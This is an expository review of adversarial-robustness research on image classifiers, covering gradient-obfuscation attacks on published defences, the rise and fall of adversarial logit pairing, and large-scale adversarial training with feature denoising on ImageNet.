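Attackers use reparameterisation to get around vanishing and exploding gradients. Suppose a defence uses a loop g to change an image x before passing it to the classifier f. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then sets x = h(z) and searches over z. Since f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), the attacker can compute the gradient without differentiating through the loop.

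Athalye and colleagues applied this to Defense-GAN, an MNIST defence. It uses a generator, G, which turns a list of numbers z into an image of a digit. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that makes G(z) closest to x, and then classifies G(z) in place of x. The obvious choice for h is G itself, because the closest generated image to G(z) is G(z). The attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

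where the first part keeps the generated digit close to the original, the second is small when the classifier gets it wrong, and c sets the balance between them. The search took 50,000 steps and under a minute per image. It succeeded every time, with changes 1.46 times as large on average as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

This result applies to an ideal Defense-GAN that always finds the closest generated image. The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and shifts the adversarial image slightly, which is enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the real defence with BPDA and succeeded only 45% of the time. They also broke PixelDefend with BPDA, so reparameterisation did not defeat any of the nine defences as their designers had built them.

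### Results

| Defence | Image set | Perturbation limit | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| LID | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 5% |
| SAP | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
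| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | None found | 15% |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 is about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 limits are root-mean-square averages per colour value, so they are not comparable with the ℓ2 lengths given earlier for whole images.

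PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9% under attack, compared with the 46% its designers had claimed. Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, so it is fair to call the defence broken. LID is less clear-cut, because its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. The designers had, however, argued that the detector was hard to evade because their own attack on it had failed. Without taking LID into account, Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. LID passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

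### The two ImageNet defences

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove adversarial perturbations from an image before classifying it. They tested three simple transformations: cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and reducing each colour value to 3 bits. They also tested two more elaborate ones. Total variance minimisation drops pixels at random and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the image from similar 5×5 patches, taken from a database of a million patches cut from clean images.

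Guo and colleagues reported that their best defences stopped 60% of attacks when the attacker had the network's weights but did not know that the defence transformed images, and 90% when the attacker also lacked the weights. They argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable. In their view, adversarial training was at a disadvantage because it produces a differentiable network, which an attacker can target with standard methods.

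Athalye and colleagues reproduced the defence's accuracy of over 60% at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues considered. They then used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against JPEG compression and bit reduction, and both together against the other two. Accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. Guo and colleagues had expected image quilting to be hard to approximate with a differentiable function, but Athalye and colleagues left it out of the backward pass.

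The size of the perturbation is slightly uncertain because the published paper's table lists an average of 0.005 per colour value, while its text lists 0.05. Both are supposed to correspond to a change 1% as long as the image, with both measured as vectors. If a typical colour value is around 0.5, 1% of it is 0.005, so the table is probably right. Athalye and colleagues also noted, after talking to the designers, that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

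Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299×299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331×331 frame. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence needs no training. Combined with an ensemble-trained network, it came second of 107 in the NIPS 2017 competition.

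Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the randomisation. They wrote that attacking all the patterns at once would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge, so they chose 21 representative patterns and built adversarial examples to fool the network under all 21. The strongest of these attacks left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly.

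The perturbations had fitted the 21 patterns too closely. One iterative attack cut accuracy to 0.6% on the patterns used to build it but only to 62.9% on new random ones. An attacker can avoid this without processing all 12,528 patterns by using EOT to estimate the average gradient from a few fresh patterns at each step. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and hit the chosen target class every time. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws. They also used a smaller perturbation limit, 0.031, than the 10/255 (0.039) used for the 32.8% figure.

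Athalye, Carlini and Wagner objected in principle to relying on the attacker's lack of computing power. If finding adversarial examples takes ten seconds for one network and one second for another, the extra time doesn't make the first network more robust.

Uesato and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in a study focused on attacks that do not need gradients. At ε = 2/255, a quarter of the limit that Athalye and colleagues used against randomisation, they reduced accuracy to 0% for input transformations and below 1% for randomisation. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of BPDA or EOT.

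In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini reduced two more ImageNet defences to 0% accuracy at ε = 4/255 (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*). Breaking Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then removes the noise, required BPDA. The other defence was the denoising network that Uesato and colleagues had already defeated. It is fully differentiable, has no randomness and does not obfuscate gradients, so ordinary PGD was enough. Its designers had tested it only against attackers who did not know it was there. Athalye and Carlini argue that security against such attackers is of no practical use, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

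### Warning signs

Several of the original papers contained evidence that their attacks were not working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed four warning signs of this in an early version of their paper and added a fifth in the published version. Each is a result that should not occur if the attack is searching well.

A one-step attack that does better than an iterative one is a warning sign. In a white-box test, several steps should fool the network at least as often as one, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck, though it may just have a bad step size, or the two attacks may have different aims. The 32.8% accuracy that Xie and colleagues reported came from one-step FGSM, while their two iterative attacks left 62.9% and 81.3%. This gap may reflect different aims, because the iterative attacks searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would fool the network, and a change that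 only just succeeds is easy for a new random pattern to undo. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap with total variance minimisation, which at matched perturbation sizes had 31.4% accuracy under FGSM and 41.0% to 48.4% under three iterative attacks. Their attacker did not know about the transformation, though, so this was partly a transfer test, in which one-step attacks often do relatively well.

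A defence's results are also suspicious if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, because a white-box attacker could run the black-box attack too. With adversarial training added, thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another network. The transfer result shows that the 80% figure was too high, but not by how much. Finding no such gap is only weak evidence that the white-box attack was strong, since a transfer attack can fail just because the two networks are too different.

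The third sign is an attack that falls short of 100% success even with no limit on the perturbation. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the picture entirely, so success is always possible. An unlimited attack in the Defense-GAN paper fooled the paper's most vulnerable model 30% of the time and its strongest less than 5% of the time. That attack was clearly failing, but a failing attack does not prove that the defence is worthless. Athalye and colleagues still could not get the real defence below 55% accuracy at their chosen limit.

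Random sampling can also show that a gradient attack is not working properly, if 100,000 or more random points within the limit include an adversarial example that the attack missed. Finding none this way is little reassurance, because random noise is a very weak attack.

The published version adds another sign, which is accuracy that does not fall as the perturbation limit grows. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 16, so the best attack at the larger limit is at least as strong. The 2016 ImageNet network trained with one-step attacks showed this pattern. Here too, a badly tuned attack might produce the same result even if the network's gradients are good.

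The early version stated that every gradient-obfuscating defence known to its authors failed at least one of the four tests. The published version says only that the signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". A defence that shows none of these signs may still have been tested badly. The denoising network, for example, failed because nobody had tried a white-box attack on it.

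One of the nine results was wrong and went uncorrected for more than two years. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini had reimplemented SAP incorrectly. His version did not average its output over many random runs, as the real defence does. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, he had to double the number of samples that decide which activations survive, so fewer were pruned and the defence was weaker. The 2018 attack failed against the correct version, and targeted attacks succeeded less than half the time even after 10,000 steps.

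Adversarial examples built on the undefended network fooled SAP 70% of the time, more often than the white-box attack did, which was a sign that the white-box attack was flawed. Dhillon and Carlini concluded that the undefended network's gradients were more useful for the attack. They kept the random pruning on the forward pass, removed it on the backward pass, and reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. The original verdict was therefore right, though the experiment behind it had not established it. They found the mistake only because both groups had released their code. They also caution that BPDA often makes attacks worse unless applied very carefully, so a failed BPDA attack is not good evidence that a defence works.

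### Why adversarial training held up

At test time, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is an ordinary network with different weights. It has no rounding, randomness or long iterative computation, so an attacker doesn't need BPDA, EOT or reparameterisation. Gradient attacks reduced its accuracy to 47% at ε = 0.031, which was consistent with what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Athalye and colleagues said in their talk that they "were not able to break it at all". The original evaluation had also included tests for all the warning signs.

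A network with an ordinary structure can still learn to mislead attacks, as the ImageNet network trained against one-step attacks did. Training against PGD makes this harder because the network has to withstand attacks that follow many gradients instead of one. The verdict on PGD training is based on experiments, including those of Uesato and colleagues, whose attacks also left accuracy at about 47%. Neither they nor Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried the method on ImageNet, so it remained unclear whether it would work at that scale.

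A defence survived this study if its claims were accurate, even if it was not very robust. Cascade adversarial training, the other survivor, trains partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier network. At ε = 0.015, its accuracy was only about 15%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy because the defence's designers had already run a strong attack and reported the poor result.

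Several designers had suggested combining their defence with adversarial training, but this can reduce robustness, as it did with thermometer encoding. Buckman and colleagues reported that the combination raised white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure with the original attack, then used BPDA to reduce it to 30%, 17 points below adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used to generate training examples, so the network never learned to withstand stronger attacks. One-step training had failed on ImageNet for much the same reason. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network neither harmed nor improved its robustness.

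Athalye and colleagues did not test most of the other combinations. They gave no result for the best model of Xie and colleagues. That model put random resizing and padding in front of an ensemble-trained network, and it kept at least 86% accuracy in Xie and colleagues' own tests. The ensemble-trained networks had almost no white-box robustness, so nearly all of the combined model's robustness would have had to come from the randomisation, which had provided none on Inception v3.

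## Adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on multi-step attacks, an experiment missing from earlier work. This training alone gave very little robustness, but adding their own technique, adversarial logit pairing, seemed to give a lot. They reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier method. Four months later, another group reduced the accuracy of a network trained with pairing to 0.6%, mainly by running a standard attack for longer.

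### Pairing the logits

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The network picks the class with the highest logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network has three classes, dog, cat and car, and a clean picture of a dog gives logits of 5, 2 and 0. The corresponding probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. An adversarial version of the picture gives logits of 3, 2.5 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 60.4%, 36.6% and 3.0%. The network still classifies the picture as a dog, but with much lower confidence.

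Adversarial training would raise the probability of "dog" for the altered picture. Pairing adds a penalty for the difference between the two sets of logits:

loss = (average loss on the batch) + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

Here f(x) stands for the logits of image x, x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of xᵢ, m is the number of pairs, D measures distance, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If D is the sum of squared differences, the penalty for the two dog pictures is 2² + 0.5² + 0² = 4.25.

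Kannan and colleagues argued that adversarial training teaches the network that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but leaves out the useful information that it resembles one particular clean picture. They hoped that pairing would make the logits depend on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears. An older method, virtual adversarial training, also matches the probabilities for the clean and altered versions, but pairing consistently did better on MNIST. They suggested this may be because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only pairing penalises such a shift.

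The penalty can also fall without any gain in robustness. Halving every logit cuts a squared penalty to a quarter without changing the predicted class. The penalty also covers only the adversarial examples that the training attack finds, so a network can reduce it by becoming harder to attack with that method alone. Adversarial training with one-step attacks had failed in this way on ImageNet.

### The ImageNet runs

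Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 with 53 workers running in parallel on Nvidia P100 processors, which took about six days. Half of each batch was clean images and half was their adversarial versions. The training attacks were targeted, as were the attacks in the evaluation, which took at most 10 steps. These were the white-box results at ε = 16/255:

| Training | Network | Accuracy under attack |
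|---|---|---|
| One-step (Kurakin and colleagues, 2016) | Inception v3 | 1.5% |
| Multi-step | Inception v3 | 3.9% |
| Multi-step with pairing | Inception v3 | 27.9% |
| Multi-step with pairing | ResNet-101 | 30.2% |

Clean accuracy with pairing was 72%. Two other techniques that discourage overconfident predictions did far worse than pairing on ResNet-101. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the right answer, scored 1.6%, and mixup, which trains it on blends of two images, scored 0.1%.

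The 3.9% is the figure that bears on whether adversarial training scales, and it only weakly supports the claim that it does. The network kept only about one in twenty of its correct answers under a short attack that had to produce a particular wrong class. The paper's list of contributions includes answering this question but doesn't give the answer. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) interpreted the paper as claiming that the method of Mądry and colleagues was ineffective at this scale.

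The 3.9% result is also weak evidence that adversarial training fails at ImageNet scale, because it comes from a different method than that of Mądry and colleagues, who trained only on adversarial images and used untargeted attacks. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, later reached 49.7% without pairing under the same 10-step protocol, although they also used a different network.

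Engstrom and colleagues' table gives 1.5% as the claimed accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defence, but Kannan and colleagues had reported 3.9% for their version of that defence and 1.5% for Kurakin and colleagues' one-step method.

The main results showed no clear sign of gradient masking. Transfer attacks left the paired Inception v3 with 46.7% accuracy and the paired ResNet-101 with 36.0%. Both figures are higher than the white-box ones, as they should be when the white-box attack works. Adversarial examples made with a paired network also substantially reduced the accuracy of models trained with ensemble adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no certificate of robustness and that someone might develop attacks against their method.

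### Pairing without adversarial examples

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both methods first add random noise to the training images, and both require almost no extra computation because the penalty uses only logits the network already computes.

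Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing seemed to work surprisingly well on small images. On MNIST, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 93.2% for multi-step adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing kept 39.1%, compared with 44.4%.

It is not obvious why training a model to give similar logits to a picture of a dog and a picture of a lorry would protect either picture. Small logits also flatten the loss, which could slow a gradient attack even if adversarial examples still exist. The results were therefore at least as good a reason to doubt the attack as to trust the defences, and later tests supported that doubt.

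### The effect of more attack steps

In July 2018 Engstrom and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had trained with adversarial logit pairing and released. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the accompanying evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100. This alone reduced accuracy significantly, though they did not publish the resulting figure. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

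With random targets at ε = 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network classified 98.6% of images as the attacker's target class. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. An undefended network did about as badly.

The attack needed no new technique, and the threat model was the one Kannan and colleagues had chosen. The attack simply had more time.

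Ten steps can be too few for an attack. Suppose each step moves a colour value by 2, the limit is 16, and the most damaging change is to raise the value by the full 16. Starting from the clean value, the attack needs eight steps in the right direction. If one of its 10 steps goes the wrong way, it can still reach 16, because 9 − 1 = 8. If two go the wrong way, it ends at 12. An attack this short works well only if the gradient points in nearly the same direction all the way, so it can fail against a network whose gradient changes direction a few times.

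A month before this result, Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, had used the ImageNet figures to calculate when pairing would be worth the loss in clean accuracy. The paired network would make fewer mistakes than an undefended one if about 7.1% or more of its inputs were adversarial. But he warned that accuracies under attack are usually upper bounds, and that a smarter attack could change the comparison. If the paired network's accuracy under attack were 0.6% instead of 27.9%, and the undefended network got every adversarial example wrong, the threshold would rise to nearly 80%.

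### Three possible causes

Engstrom and colleagues suggested three reasons for the failure, two about the training objective and one about the shape of the loss around each image.

They pointed out that Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss only on adversarial images, whereas pairing also includes the loss on clean ones. In the version that Engstrom and colleagues analysed, the classification loss applied only to clean images, so adversarial examples affected training only through the pairing penalty. That penalty does not depend on which class has the highest logit. If a clean picture of a dog has logits of 2.0 for "dog" and 1.9 for "cat", and its adversarial version has 1.9 and 2.0, the squared penalty is only 0.02, even though the network misclassifies the adversarial version. In the earlier example the penalty was 4.25, even though the network classified both versions correctly.

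They also criticised the use of targeted attacks in training. The inner problem in the min-max objective is to find the perturbation that most increases the loss for the true class. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class, so training may leave out the perturbations that would harm the network most. Kannan and colleagues cited Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's recommendation to use targeted attacks on ImageNet, but that advice was for people evaluating attacks. A successful targeted attack is impressive, but a defence that stops only targeted attacks is weaker than one that also stops untargeted attacks.

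The evidence for this second criticism is mixed. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64 images. When half of each batch was adversarial, training on untargeted attacks gave 17.9% accuracy under their strongest random-target attack, against 9.4% for training on targeted attacks. They took this as confirmation. But when the whole batch was adversarial, untargeted training did worse (12.5% against 16.3%), and its clean accuracy was only 19.6%. Xie, Wu and colleagues also trained on targeted attacks, and their ImageNet networks withstood far longer targeted attacks than the 10-step ones used here. Targeted training therefore can't be the whole explanation. The clean images look like a more serious problem, especially as Xie and Yuille later found that adding them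 to the batches nearly halved robust accuracy.

The third explanation comes from plots of the loss around individual test images. Engstrom and colleagues moved each image along the sign of its gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the loss at each point. Around some images, the paired network's loss was "bumpier" than an ordinary network's, and lower close to the image. They also followed the attack step by step and found that it nearly always needed more steps on the paired network but still succeeded. Pairing had slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples, so an evaluation that stopped after 10 or 20 steps would have overstated the network's robustness.

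### Was it the right network?

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in their paper came from different networks they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues noted that the investigation of those networks was still under way.

The attack's code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, describes a ResNet-v2-50 and ImageNet images reduced to 64×64, while the original paper's main results were for Inception v3 and ResNet-101. Inception v3 normally takes 299×299 images, which have about 22 times as many pixels.

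Mosbach and colleagues raised a more important objection. Engstrom and colleagues broke a network trained with pairing to classify only clean images, but Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended pairing with mixed batches, in which the network also learns to classify the adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues' experiments on Tiny ImageNet suggest that this difference matters a lot. Under their strongest attack, a network trained with pairing to classify only clean images kept 0.8% accuracy, while one trained with pairing and mixed batches kept 13.5%.

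The 0.6% and 27.9% figures describe different networks, so the first does not refute the second. But it removes most of the reason to believe the 27.9%, which was measured with attacks of at most 10 steps. On Tiny ImageNet, the strongest attack cut the mixed-batch network's accuracy to about half of the 26.3% it had under a 10-step attack. If the unreleased Inception v3 had lost the same proportion, its accuracy would have been about 14%, but this is only a guess because outsiders could not test that network.

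### What restarts revealed

Mosbach and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps, and then repeated the best attack from many random starting points. They counted an image as correctly classified only if every attempt failed. Since Kannan and colleagues had not released networks trained with their two cheap methods, Mosbach and colleagues trained their own:

| Image set and method | Default attack, one start | More and larger steps, one start | The same, many starts |
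|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean logit pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

On the 0–255 scale, the perturbation limit was 76.5 for MNIST and 16 for the other two datasets. "Many starts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the others.

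On MNIST, the default attack takes 40 steps of 2.55. The stronger one takes 200 steps of 50, each almost two-thirds of the perturbation limit, which may help it jump over small bumps in the loss. Logit squeezing still had 39.0% accuracy against the stronger attack from a single start, and restarts lowered that by another 34 points. Plots of the loss showed many local peaks, where a gradient attack stops because every small move lowers the loss. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 attempts will find an adversarial example more than 99.99% of the time.

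Mosbach and colleagues also ran the gradient-free attack of Uesato and colleagues, but it too overestimated robustness. With one start, it left the MNIST model trained with logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy, at least ten times the true figure. The networks had usable gradients, but following them led to poor local maxima of the loss, where a local search without gradients can also get stuck.

They also tested a paired Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had pretrained on full ImageNet and released. Its accuracy was 31.8% under the 10-step attack, 10.0% with 400 larger steps and 3.6% with 100 restarts. A weak attack can also mislead readers about which method is better. Under the 10-step attack, the released network did better than one trained entirely on adversarial images without pairing, which scored 25.5%. Under the strongest attack, the unpaired network kept 16.3%, more than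 four times the released network's accuracy.

### How much pairing adds

Pairing did seem to help in some of these experiments. The table compares networks trained with and without it, all under the strongest attack:

| Image set | Mixed batches | Mixed batches with pairing | All-adversarial batches | All-adversarial batches with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
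| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

With mixed batches, pairing raised accuracy on all three image sets, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. With all-adversarial batches, it lowered accuracy on MNIST and made almost no difference on the other two sets, and the 0.2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet came with a 4.2-point loss of clean accuracy. Pairing may partly make up for including clean images in a batch by tying their logits to those of the adversarial images, which would explain why it adds little when there are no clean images. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and apparently a single training run, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

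Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains reflected real robustness or a loss surface still too distorted for their attack to work. Either way, the gains were much smaller than the 24 points Kannan and colleagues had reported on ImageNet.

Results on small images were a poor guide to results on larger ones. Pairing with clean images alone, the recipe that Engstrom and colleagues broke, kept 88.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, slightly more than adversarial training without pairing. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7%, the highest figure of any network in the comparison. On Tiny ImageNet it kept at most 1.4% in networks trained from scratch, and 3.6% in the released network, which was pretrained on full ImageNet. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) accepts that pairing failed on ImageNet but reports gains on smaller image sets that survive attacks of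 up to 1,000 steps.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) reports a similar split. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, a CIFAR-10 network trained with pairing kept 37.7% accuracy, compared with 34.5% for PGD training without pairing. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with pairing fell to 0.4% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. But the ImageNet network trained on PGD without pairing kept only 0.2% under AutoAttack, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence about pairing in particular.

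Pairing may still help against changes that aren't adversarial. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) describes tests of a public Tiny ImageNet network fine-tuned with pairing, apparently the one whose accuracy Mosbach and colleagues reduced to 3.6% with their attacks. The tests used sequences of images in which noise, blur, weather effects and other disturbances changed gradually. With pairing, the predicted class changed between successive images 41% less often. A network can therefore become much more stable under ordinary disturbances and still have an adversarial example near almost every image.

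### After the break

No corrected ImageNet figure seems to have been published for the unreleased networks. The pairing code, hosted in the research collection of Google's TensorFlow software library, was later moved to TensorFlow's list of unmaintained projects. The list names a conference for each of the two earlier ImageNet papers that Kurakin worked on, but none for the pairing paper. Xie, Wu and colleagues, however, cited the pairing paper as a NIPS 2018 publication and called its claimed robustness "subject to controversy".

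Two of the three researchers who proposed logit pairing, Goodfellow and Kurakin, did change how they advised others to test defences. In February 2019, they co-authored the evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues with Athalye, who had helped break their method. The guide advises evaluators to double the number of attack steps and check that the attack does no better. It also cites the paper by Engstrom and colleagues when warning that attacks with few steps need much more care.

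## Multi-step training on 128 GPUs

In December 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues trained ImageNet networks, the best of which classified 42.6% of validation images correctly after 2,000 PGD steps at ε = 16/255. Five months earlier, an attack of at most 1,000 steps at the same ε had reduced the accuracy of a network trained with logit pairing to 0.6%. The best network used a new design called feature denoising, but an ordinary network trained in the same way reached 39.2%.

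### The recipe

The training closely followed the method of Mądry and colleagues. For each batch, Xie and colleagues ran 30 PGD steps against the current network, then updated the weights using only the altered images. Each step changed a colour value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, and the total change was limited to 16. The attack started from random points for 80% of batches and from the clean images for the rest. The main difference from the earlier method was that Xie and colleagues aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class.

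Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, standard networks with 101 and 152 layers, for 110 passes through the training set. They used 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 images on each, for a batch of 4,096. Training took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152.

The longer run took 6,656 GPU-hours, or about nine months on one GPU. It computed roughly 4.2 billion image gradients for the attack (110 passes × 1.28 million images × 30 steps). Kannan and colleagues had used 53 older P100 GPUs for about six days, or around 7,600 GPU-hours, so a shortage of hardware does not obviously explain their weaker results.

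### What the denoising blocks add

A network turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that record where it has detected particular patterns. Xie and colleagues noticed that a perturbation too small to see in the image could fill these maps with strong activity in irrelevant places. Their denoising block replaces the features xᵢ at each position i with a weighted average over all positions:

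yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight f depends on the features at the two positions, and C normalises the total. In the best version, the weights add up to 1. A 1×1 convolution, which is a small learned layer, then processes the average, and the block adds the result to its input to preserve useful detail. Xie and colleagues put four such blocks in ResNet-152.

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
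|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

(The plain network's 100-step figure comes from Xie and Yuille, who used the same training code and got the same results at 10 and 2,000 steps.)

Xie and colleagues compared their 55.7% with the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had reported for logit pairing, a gain of 27.8 percentage points. The plain ResNet-152 accounts for 24.6 of those points and the denoising blocks for the other 3.2. The 24.6 points include the effect of changing the network as well as the training, and Xie and colleagues caution that the two systems differ in several ways.

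The denoising blocks' smaller contribution does not seem to come just from having more layers. Adding four ordinary blocks helped less, as did adding four blocks with the 1×1 convolution but no averaging. With averaging but no convolution, accuracy under the 100-step attack was 36.8%, worse than with no blocks. The blocks made no significant difference to networks trained only on clean images. Xie and colleagues could not find a good way to measure the noise in the feature maps, so their explanation of why denoising helps relies mostly on pictures of the maps.

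*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) independently confirmed the main result, measuring 43.4% accuracy for the denoising network under a 1,000-step attack with random targets. The gradient-free attack of Uesato and colleagues left accuracy at 63.7%. It was much weaker than PGD, so it gave no sign of gradient masking, but the same attack had also overestimated the robustness of a network trained with logit squeezing.

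### The 2018 competition

Xie and colleagues also entered the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018, the successor to the NIPS 2017 contest. GeekPwn (2018), the Shanghai hacking event that hosted the competition, named their team the winner of the defence track. Their entry used a different network, ResNeXt-101, with a denoising block after every residual block. It scored 50.6% on a secret set of ImageNet-like images against 48 attacks submitted by other entrants. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%.

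An image counted as correct only if the network correctly classified all 48 altered versions of it. If each attack independently fooled a network on 5% of images, the network would score only 0.95⁴⁸, or about 8.5%. Real attacks tend to succeed on the same images, but a single effective attack is still enough to ruin a score. Xie and colleagues ran their own test under this rule, using the five best attacks from 2017. The 2017 winner, the denoising network that Athalye and Carlini had broken with ordinary PGD, scored 0.04%. The plain ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, and four denoising blocks raised this to 46.4%.

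The perturbation limit in the competition was 32, twice the limit used in training. But the attackers had no access to the defending networks and only about one second per image. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, report that the time limit forced them to cut an existing attack from 10 steps to 7 to keep using eight source networks. They won the untargeted attack track with a network already trained to produce perturbations of up to 16, and doubled its output to use the larger limit. They also came third in defence, and wrote that adversarial training on ImageNet was "computationally impractical".

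The competition result is good evidence of robustness to transfer attacks but weaker evidence of white-box robustness. Under a 100-step white-box attack at ε = 16/255, the winning network kept 40.4% accuracy, slightly less than the plain ResNet-152 did.

### Why it worked

The multi-step network that scored 3.9% for Kannan and colleagues differed from the plain ResNet-152 in many ways. It was an Inception v3, and half of each training batch was clean. Its training attack probably took 10 steps, the number Xie and Yuille give for the related pairing runs. It also used a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

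In 2019, Xie and Yuille tested several of these differences on ResNet-152 at ε = 16/255. The table shows accuracy under a 2,000-step attack with random targets:

| Attack steps in training | All-adversarial batches | Mixed batches | Mixed batches, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% |

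Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered accuracy under attack by only 3.3 points with all-adversarial batches, but removed all robustness with mixed batches. Zoran and colleagues found a somewhat larger drop of 6.7 points with a modified ResNet-152, whose accuracy under a 1,000-step attack was 36.2% after 30-step training and 29.5% after 10-step training. In both studies, the longer training attack also lowered clean accuracy.

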